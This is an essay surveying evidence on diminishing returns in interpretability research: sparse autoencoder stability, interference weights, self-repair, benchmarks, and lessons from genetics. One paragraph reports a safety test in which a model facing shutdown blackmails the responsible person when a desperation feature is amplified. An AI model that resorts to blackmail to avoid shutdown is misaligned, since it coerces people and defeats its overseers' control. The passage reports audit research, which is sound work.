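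They prove that if the atoms combine freely enough, no exact description can use fewer features at a time than the atoms do, and any shorter list of features must sometimes use at least twice as many. A single "blue square" feature can replace the two features "blue" and "square" only if blueness and squareness are simply present or absent. If their strengths vary independently, a single feature that mixes them in fixed proportions can't describe something that is intensely blue and only roughly square. The proof doesn't establish whether the atoms of a real model vary like this.

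Peng and colleagues also show that an SAE too short to hold every atom should still find the commonest ones. Their guarantee covers an atom if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit on the list. For the long-tailed model from earlier, in which frequencies fall as k^−(1+α), the number of atoms it covers grows with the length of the list, m, in proportion to

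m^(α/(1+α))

Making the list 1,000 times as long multiplies the number of guaranteed atoms by about 32 when α = 1, but by less than 2 when α = 0.1. SAEs did much better than this minimum in the researchers' simulations, but the theory guarantees little about rare features when the tail is very long.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to one with 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and came back in still larger ones, as the theory predicts. A feature for words starting with "a" did this, but it no longer disappeared when the researchers let more features be active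 in the smaller SAEs. Splitting may therefore result partly from forcing descriptions to be too short. Chanin and colleagues were less hopeful, since no setting they tried got rid of absorption.

About 2,900 features from the small SAE persist, equal to 2% of the largest list. The test therefore supports a stable set of common features but reveals little about the other 98%. Peng and colleagues have not tried it on models that generate text.

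Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 after training 96 SAEs with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, though their SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and their matching rule was looser. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

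The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, even though their directions differed. Different sets of directions can describe the same space equally well, just as surveyors can locate any point in a field by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. In four dimensions, every axis in one such set can be at least 60 degrees from every axis in another. By the 0.7 rule, the two sets would have no features in common, although they describe the same space.

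A model may represent some concepts along curves or curved surfaces rather than as single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving the activations along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may cover such a curve with many features, each for a small stretch, and SAEs trained with different random seeds can divide it in different but equally valid places. The real unit would then be the whole curve rather than any one feature.

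These results make seed dependence less alarming than it looks from the 30% figure alone. Common features are fairly stable, and many of the rest seem to be different descriptions of a shared region. But the regions are harder to explain than single features, and the least stable features are mostly rare ones, which are the features safety researchers most need a reliable list of.

### Two features for "green"

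Even a feature that every SAE finds might not do what its label suggests. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked one of Anthropic's models for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features seemed interchangeable. Both responded to "green" in similar passages, promoted words related to green, and were in similar layers. But the model's answer changed to "Red" when the researchers suppressed one of them and stayed "Green" when they suppressed the other.

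The features differ in what they connect to. Feature B leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Feature A leads to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. So the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Feature A was active on the question about grass much as a stretch of DNA can be active in a cell where it has no function, but its effect on the hex code prompt shows that it was not junk.

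To see whether connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the place it gave the right feature:

score = (place − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

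| What Opus saw about each feature | Score | Average place in a group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 | 2.4 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Those texts and the features it leads to | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.1 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and even the best result was far from reliable. There were only a few groups, and they were deliberately hard, so ordinary features may be easier to tell apart. But when several features share a label, the label alone is not enough to show which one matters.

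This can affect a safety audit. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. Researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. It was also the only one whose connections suggested a role in acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

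### Connections that do nothing useful

A feature's connections are hard to interpret because many of them are accidental. A model's parts exchange information through the numbers in the residual stream. One part affects another directly if the direction it writes in overlaps with the direction the other reads. Researchers can calculate this overlap, called a virtual weight, for any pair of parts.

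The stream has far fewer numbers than there are parts, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a stream of 256 numbers, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by 1/√256, or about 0.06. If a part has 4,096 possible targets, its largest overlap with any of them would be about 0.22 by chance alone, and a researcher who sorted the connections by size might start with that one.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such useless or harmful connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these weights a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and say the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which follow only one prompt at a time, was to avoid them.

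In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found such weights in a trained model. The model has a single layer and can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with the final "E". But the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection can therefore only make the model's predictions worse. It usually does very little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

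They used two measures to separate such connections from useful ones. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without the connection, so a harmful connection has a negative score. The size of a connection predicted neither well. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mixture of helpful and harmful. ENCODE's critics similarly distinguished DNA that does something from DNA that does something useful. Training, like natural selection, has little power to remove a harmful part with a tiny effect.

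Turner and colleagues can measure usefulness far more directly than geneticists can, but the results are only partly encouraging. The model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from a starting point of around 3.3. Many of the rest still helped, though:

| Share of total helpfulness kept | Share of connections needed | Number of connections |
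|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | About 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | About 45 million |

Raising the share explained from 90% to 99% cuts the unexplained remainder to a tenth and takes 5.6 times as many connections. At that rate, halving the remainder takes about 1.7 times as many, so the tail is much shorter than the one Pythia's scaling law implies. But explaining even 90% of what these connections contribute would mean reading nearly three times as many numbers as the original model contains. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would solve this, since a network can look dense when described in one set of units and sparse in another.

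### Parts that cover for one another

Removing a part to find out what it does can mislead if other parts then change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often took over some of the removed layer's work, and some late layers that normally suppress the model's top answer suppressed it less. These changes were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70% of the lost support for the right answer. A layer there that contributed 1 unit of support would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3.

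Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads in several families of models. They calculate self-repair by comparing the actual change in the score of the right token with the change in what the head itself contributes:

self-repair = Δ(score) − Δ(direct contribution)

If a head that contributes 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

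Living things can also compensate for lost parts. In the laboratory, yeast can survive the loss of any one of about 80% of its genes, partly because other genes do similar work. Some organisms also react to the damage. In 2015, Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and colleagues found that zebrafish developed severe blood vessel defects when a treatment blocked the gene *egfl7*, but had no obvious defects when a mutation broke it. In the mutants, related genes had become more active.

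If either of two parts can do a job, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary, so researchers have to test pairs. Yeast has about 6,000 genes and therefore about 18 million pairs. A team led by Charles Boone, Brenda Andrews and Chad Myers reported in 2016 that it had tested most of them and found about 900,000 in which the combined effect differed from what would be expected from the single deletions. Pairs of neurons in a language model are easier to test, but a large model has millions of neurons and therefore trillions of pairs.

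In a neural network, researchers can also avoid this problem by holding every later part at its original value while they remove one, which blocks any repair and isolates the removed part's direct contribution. This method misses the part's effects through other parts, so it doesn't replace removal alone. A large gap between the two results shows where repair may be happening. Geneticists have no comparable way to freeze the rest of a cell.

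### Rules or lists of exceptions

Context dependence is much less of a problem if a short rule describes it. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. They suggested that such features might form a family, each combining a word with a context. If so, the features for 1,000 words in 100 contexts would need 1,100 descriptions instead of 100,000.

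Real families will have exceptions. If a fraction e of the combinations don't follow the rule and need their own entry, the total is

1,100 + 100,000e

With 1% exceptions it is 2,100, and with 10% it is 11,100. The rule still saves a lot of work at 10%, but nine-tenths of the remaining work is exceptions. Nobody has measured e for a large language model, and absorption could make e look higher than it is, because an SAE can create exceptions that the model doesn't have.

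There are good signs for rules. Bhalla and colleagues' curves replace many separate features with a position along a line. The two green features follow a rule as well, since each matters when the prompt calls for the things it connects to. Even self-repair is partly regular. Before a model chooses a token, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, say S′, so the same division leaves everything else larger:

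Δ(score) = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δ(direct contribution)

If the right token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism might account for about 30% of self-repair.

They doubt that simple rules will cover the rest of the self-repair, some of which came from small sets of neurons that differed from prompt to prompt. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in one GPT-2 task to two attention heads. That result is clear, but it covers only a single task in a small model. Biologists have sometimes done better. Stainier's group later found that the zebrafish's response depends on the decay of faulty RNA from the broken gene, and that mutants that make no such RNA don't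 compensate. It took them years to explain one kind of compensation, but the explanation applies to many genes.

Some behaviour may not be located in any single part. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The habit came from many rules about other things, and no line of code stated it. A complete list of the program's parts would therefore not include the habit, and the same could be true of a language model's goals.

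So far, rules describe what a part does in an undisturbed network better than they describe how the network reacts when someone removes the part. This helps researchers who want to understand or monitor a model more than those who want to repair one by removing parts. Rules also describe common features better than rare ones, though that may be partly because researchers have studied common features more.

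## Signs of diminishing returns and how to measure them

Explanatory returns should stay roughly steady as research goes on if short rules cover most of what a network does, but fall if most of its behavior consists of exceptions. Six signs would help researchers tell which is happening.

| Sign | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of effort removes a smaller share of the remainder | Share explained at several levels of effort | The share removed holds steady or rises |
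| Added parts stop improving prediction on new inputs | Accuracy on inputs that researchers did not use to build the explanation | Accuracy keeps rising as they add parts |
| Explanations do not transfer to the next model | How much of an old explanation still holds, and how much work it saves | Each new model takes less work than the last |
| Simple baselines do as well | Results on the same task with and without the interpretability method | An important task that only the interpretability method can do |
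| Methods disagree about the same model | Agreement between independent methods | Agreement rises as the methods improve |
| The explanation grows as fast as the list of behaviours it covers | Length of the explanation as the list gets longer | The explanation grows more slowly than the list |

### How much each doubling removes

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of four sizes on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much of the variance in new activations each SAE explained and fitted a formula to the results. The formula implies that SAEs of this kind could explain at most 76% of the variance, even with unlimited features and data. Whether returns are falling depends on whether that limit is real.

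| Features | Variance explained | Share of everything unexplained that the last doubling removed | Share of the gap below 76% that the last doubling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | – | – |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 8.1% | 26% |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 5.6% | 29% |

Each doubling of the number of features explained a smaller share of what was still unexplained than the one before, but closed a slightly larger share of the gap below the ceiling. The last column is steady partly because the fitted formula is a power law, in which each doubling closes a constant share of that gap. Returns per feature still fall when the share is constant, because each doubling adds twice as many features as the last.

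The ceiling also depends on the type of SAE. Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to SAEs with an average of 32 active features per token. Another SAE, with about 100 active features, exceeded that ceiling, explaining 76.3% of the variance with only 32,000 features and half the training. But more active features also make the description longer, so some of the gain came from a more complicated explanation.

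Effort can also be measured in several ways. Adding features kept helping, but adding distinct training data soon stopped helping. An SAE with 16,000 features did almost as well when trained on 20 million activations, each used 64 times, as on 1.28 billion distinct ones. Neither measure includes researchers' time, which may be the scarcest resource.

### A flat curve that jumps

A flat curve can mislead. Suppose a team uses one instrument to explain a network and doubles its effort four times. It then doubles it again and switches to a new instrument.

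| Total effort | Instrument | Share explained | Share of the remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 30% | – |
| 2 | Old | 36% | 8.6% |
| 4 | Old | 39% | 4.7% |
| 8 | Old | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| 16 | Old | 41.3% | 1.3% |
| 32 | New | 62% | 35% |

The old instrument's results follow the formula 42 − 12/effort, so they would stay below 42%. At an effort of 16, the team might conclude that the other 58% of the network has no explanation. The new instrument shows that at least 20 of those 58 points were unexplained because of the old method. The other 38 could also be unexplained because of the method, or because the network has no simpler description to find.

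Changing the instrument is therefore one way to tell the two limits apart. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that domain-specific SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones on the same Gemma 2 models. So the general-purpose SAEs had not reached a limit of the subject, at least in that domain. But each domain-specific SAE covers only its own domain, so explaining a whole model this way might take many of them.

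Researchers can also test a method on artificial data, where they know what there is to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and their failure was clearly a limit of the method. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

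Another test estimates how much there is to explain without identifying the individual parts. Geneticists did this when they showed that common variants together accounted for much of the missing heritability. For a network, researchers can check whether any formula, even an uninformative one, predicts what their explanation leaves out. Engels and colleagues predicted about half of the error of SAEs this way, and more than 90% of the error's size. Much of the error therefore has some structure and is not just noise.

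Sometimes the limit comes from a mismatch between the method and the subject. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Each layer's activations lie on a kind of surface, and its shape helped predict how quickly larger SAEs reduced the error in that layer. Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to test whether the shape caused the difference. The number of dimensions of the surface determined how quickly the error fell, and its curvature determined how much error remained in the largest SAE.

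A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations by adding up a few straight directions, which can follow a curve only roughly. A method that used curves might do better, so the error that would remain at any SAE size is a limit of SAEs rather than of interpretability. The evidence from real models is also more limited than the number of SAEs suggests, because only a few layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate that error.

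If a new method gets well past a plateau, the plateau came from the earlier method. Repeated plateaus can't prove that the subject itself sets the limit, because nobody can try every method. The strongest evidence for such a limit would be several unrelated methods that all work on artificial data but stop at the same level on a real model and fail on the same inputs. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied mostly failed on the same text, but they were versions of one method.

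### Predictions about new inputs

An explanation can account for more of the data without getting better at predicting anything new. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly to check for this problem. Its eight tests measure how well features detect known concepts, how easily an AI judge can predict when they are active, how accurately they reconstruct activations and how cleanly they separate one concept from another.

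As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, their reconstructions and feature descriptions generally improved, but most designs became worse at separating concepts. Broad features also missed more of the cases they should have covered because narrower features absorbed them. If these results are right, adding features made it harder to find everything the model represents about one concept.

Some apparent signs of diminishing returns may reflect faults in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six ways of scoring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the SAEBench software. Two of them, both meant to measure how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, failed basic checks. One removes the features for a misleading clue, such as gender, from a classifier that should recognise professions. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored better than a perfect one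 on this test. It is one of the tests on which larger SAEs seemed to do worse, so that result is now doubtful. Scores on the other test fell as training went on. Chanin did not audit the measure of absorption.

A test can also stop detecting progress. In Chanin's artificial data, almost every SAE detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy, yet the average match between the learned directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A team that tracked only accuracy would have seen little room for improvement. On a similar test with real text, Koriagin and colleagues found that scores barely changed as they added training data. It is hard to know whether the SAEs had stopped improving or the test could not detect the improvement.

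All of these tests are about activations, but safety researchers mostly want to predict what a model will do. The OpenAI team made a prediction of that kind about long lists and closing brackets. To measure the returns from further explanation, researchers would have to write down many such predictions before running the model and track how the success rate changes as their explanation grows.

### Starting again with each model

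Developers release new models often, so an explanation is worth much more if it also applies to the next one. Suppose explaining a behaviour in a new model takes E₀ hours from scratch and E₁ hours with the help of an old explanation. The share of work saved is

1 − E₁/E₀

If explaining a new model takes 100 hours from scratch and 30 hours with the help of an older model's explanation, the old explanation saves 70% of the time. If that saving shrinks with each generation of models, it would be a sign of diminishing returns.

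None of the studies in this section measured this, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,000 features on three sizes of the open model Qwen3. The SAE for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, explained 79.6% of the variance, compared with 74.3% for the largest, with 8 billion. Conclusions about methods also don't always transfer between models. Matryoshka SAEs were better than other designs at removing misleading clues in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because the small model barely represents concepts such as professions, though Chanin's audit makes this test weak evidence for either model.

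Some evidence also suggests that explanations can transfer between models. Separate teams found the same groups of parts behind the answer "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Llama, and Cammarata's retrained image networks seemed to organise concepts in similar ways at very different sizes. These are a few examples chosen by researchers, so they don't show how much of a typical explanation would transfer.

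### When a simpler method does as well

Interpretability takes a lot of resources, so it should do something that less demanding methods cannot. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a text involved a concept. The other was to steer the model by making it include the concept in its answers to unrelated requests.

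As in DeepMind's test of SAEs, a detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and being fluent (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as when a model writes well but never mentions the concept.

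| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

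SAE features chosen by label did far worse at detection than counting words, although counting may have benefited from quirks in texts that a language model wrote. The last row shows that the labels were a large part of the problem. Using examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap in detection between SAEs and the best method, but it did not improve steering. Prompting's advantage in steering was also greater in the larger model, where its average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07 while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17.

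Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. They chose and labelled features using the tags that people attach to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Steering with the features still did worse than prompting.

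The low score came partly from the method, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, probably because labels such as "baseball" are simpler. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, so Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones. Because they kept only the best matches, their result also doesn't show how well a typical feature would work.

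Korznikov and colleagues used a more worrying baseline, partly random SAEs. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point during training. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 compared with 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72) and on making targeted edits (0.73 compared with 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real parts. The result doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, though, because the directions could still move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

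Google DeepMind's linear probe also beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent. In all these comparisons, researchers chose the concept for the simple method to look for, whereas an SAE's main advantage should be finding things nobody has thought of. To show that SAEs are worth the extra effort, researchers could hide flaws in a model without telling the testers what they are, and see which method finds more in the same time.

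### Five methods and one DNA model

If several sound methods explain the same decision, their explanations should be compatible. The most systematic recent test used models that read DNA rather than chatbots. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) trained three such models to predict whether a particular transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. They used five interpretability methods to score how much each DNA letter mattered to the prediction. Some methods change letters and measure how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to each letter.

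Zhou and colleagues compared the methods using rank correlations, where 1 means two methods put the letters in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average correlation for each pair of methods ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.373. The methods agreed more on the letters they ranked highest. The most similar pair shared, on average, roughly 13 of their top 20.

They also checked the explanations against binding sites that biologists had found in experiments. In one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the methods almost never found the right place.

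The model may not have been using those sites, in which case the methods were not at fault. SP1 binds in DNA rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T. Zhou and colleagues matched the non-binding examples to the binding ones by chromosome and length, so a model could do well partly by noticing which letters were common overall. When they masked the letters that each method ranked highest, the predictions for these two proteins barely changed, as one would expect if the evidence were spread across the whole sequence. A method that looks for a few important letters would then fail, even though "this stretch is rich in G and C" would be a short and accurate explanation.

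Disagreement between methods is hard to interpret without further tests, because one method may be wrong or the two may measure different things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models already give reason for caution, since the features they find depend on their random starting point. A better comparison would have teams using different methods predict the effects of the same perturbations, which would show whether their disagreements matter.

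### How long the explanation gets

An explanation is most useful if it covers many behaviours without listing them one by one. Suppose its length, L, grows in proportion to Bˢ, where B is the number of behaviours it covers. Two measurements are enough to estimate s:

s = ln(L₂/L₁) / ln(B₂/B₁)

If s is 1, the explanation is no better than a list. If s is below 1, each new behaviour adds less than the one before. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, 6 features describe 9 combinations and 20 features describe 100, so

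s = ln(20/6) / ln(100/9) = 0.5

A list of compounds such as "blue square" has 9 entries for the first set and 100 for the second, so s = 1. Because the network is the same in both cases, a high s could result from the description.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. The researchers trained small networks on three tasks for which they knew roughly how many meaningful features there could be, then analysed them with larger and larger SAEs. When the penalty on active features was weak, the number of features kept growing because the SAEs split real features into smaller and smaller pieces. The number levelled off when the penalty was strong enough, but the features disappeared when it was too strong. Changing the penalty can therefore make an explanation look finite or endless. Nobody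 knows the right number of features in a large language model, so researchers can't use that number to choose the penalty.

The closest measurement from large models is inneratom-ai's count of the neurons a model needs per token, which rose by about 80% each time the total number of neurons doubled. The exponent is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85, so the number needed grew almost as fast as the model. But larger models can also do more, and the study did not count behaviours. A fair test would be to explain 10 behaviours in one model, then 100, then 1,000, and to include the rules for combining parts in the length of the explanation.

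### Papers, money and changes of plan

Counting papers or tracking budgets is much easier than measuring any of these signs, but it reveals little about returns. Publications can increase because a field is discovering more or because each discovery now takes more people. A field can also publish a great deal without explaining much more. Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to survey 3,575 papers that applied interpretability to genomics and related fields, and found that 86% used only one method, fewer than 3% checked their explanations with laboratory experiments, and most reported just one to three successes.

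Funding mostly reflects expectations, and it also rises and falls with the rest of the AI industry. A change in a team's priorities is ambiguous too, as Anthropic's was. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority but published a paper on Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools that followed its earlier collection of SAEs. Someone who counted only one of these decisions could have argued for or against diminishing returns, depending on which one they chose.

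## What geneticists changed in their methods, and what carries over

Research on depression shows how little a count of papers can reveal. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic links to the disease. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes by then, but few groups agreed with one another. Geneticists have since changed their methods in five main ways. They adopted stricter statistics, pooled their data, began to perturb genes by the thousand, described groups of genes instead of single ones, and trained AI models to predict experimental results. Interpretability researchers have their own version of each, though some suit neural networks much better than others.

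### Candidate genes and a stricter threshold

Most early depression studies tested candidate genes, which researchers chose based on theories of the disease. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, for example, so researchers often studied *SLC6A4*, the gene for a protein that moves serotonin back into nerve cells.

The studies were much too small. A review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009, all of which looked for genes whose effects depend on a person's environment, found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest link in a later GWAS of depression changed the odds of the disease by a factor of only 1.044. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that link, even at the ordinary threshold of 5%. Its expected result would then be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 345 people, the expected result is only

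2.8 × √(345 / 34,100) ≈ 0.28

standard errors from zero. Such a study would report a link about 6% of the time if the effect were real and 5% of the time if it were not, so a positive result would be almost worthless as evidence. Yet 65% of the studies in the review reported positive results. Among new findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to repeat them.

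In 2019, a team tested the 18 candidate genes that depression researchers had studied most, using samples of up to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance, tried several definitions of depression, and looked for interactions with experiences such as childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence for any of the earlier claims, and as a group the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. Candidate-gene studies continue, but according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, any single common variant is unlikely to have a large and reliable interaction with exercise.

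A GWAS tests every common variant instead of a few plausible ones. A million tests at the 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false links, so geneticists needed a much stricter threshold. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* gives the simplest derivation, dividing 0.05 by a million to get 5 × 10⁻⁸, which geneticists still use.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British project, reached a similar figure in 2007 by a different argument, which *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains. The odds that a reported link is real are

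prior odds × chance of detecting a real link / threshold

The consortium assumed prior odds of 1 in 100,000 and a 50% chance of detecting a real link. It wanted ten real links for every false one:

(1 / 100,000) × 0.5 / α = 10, so α = 5 × 10⁻⁷

At the 5% threshold, the same formula gives one real link for every 10,000 false ones. The consortium reported 21 links, and other researchers have replicated nearly all of them. Reviewers also began to expect evidence from a second group of people, as *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* describes.

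A strict threshold also excludes some real links. In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) simulated the effect of relaxing it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Studies of about 20,000 people would find more links, but 18% of the additional ones would be false, compared with 8% in studies of more than 120,000 people. They would keep the strict threshold when each follow-up is costly, such as breeding a new line of mice, and consider a looser one for analyses that combine many genes.

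Problems with replication continued after geneticists adopted the threshold. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined 332 GWAS papers that had tried to replicate their own results. Most did not report enough data to judge. In the rest, results held up less often than expected, even after a correction for the "winner's curse", the tendency of effects that have just passed a strict threshold to look larger than they are. This was partly because papers had overstated the size of their replication samples.

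### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. In interpretability, the closest equivalent is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find learned concepts in it must be wrong about where they came from.

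In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. An AI model wrote a description of each SAE feature, then used the description to predict which words in a text activated the feature. The scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model, but the random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words.

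A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so an SAE can find a feature for "house" without the network having learned anything about houses. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads across different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to only one word scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. The score rose in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but it did not rise in random networks. So this measure can separate learned concepts from simple word detectors, which the usual interpretability score can't do on the same features.

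Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and kept the trained network, while Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. The usual scores stayed high in both cases.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B random ones, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

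One example involves BERT, an older language model from Google. Simple probes on each of its layers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, because random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to pick up the sentiment.

Another example passed the test. Researchers had found that a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations when the model processes the place's name. In a small Pythia model, much of this information was already present before the first layer, where a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, that figure fell to about 38% by the end of the network, and probes on the last trained layers did significantly better. The model had therefore learned something about geography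 beyond what was in its representations of individual words, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The smallest possible p with 20 random networks is 1/21, just under 5%. Someone who tests 1,000 features and corrects for the number of tests as geneticists do needs a p of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which takes 19,999 random networks. For long lists of features, measuring how far the real result lies above the random ones is more practical. Some comparisons, such as shuffling the labels or scrambling the activations at one layer, require no retraining of the network.

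More statistics won't help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose that parts A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and that the output is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers often test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test perfectly, so extra prompts can't separate them. But if A alone were the right explanation, switching off A in the full network would always make the output 0. The output doesn't change, because B still works. Similarly, a larger GWAS can't separate two variants that people always inherit together, but an experiment that edits one of them can.

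### Pooling people and pooling models

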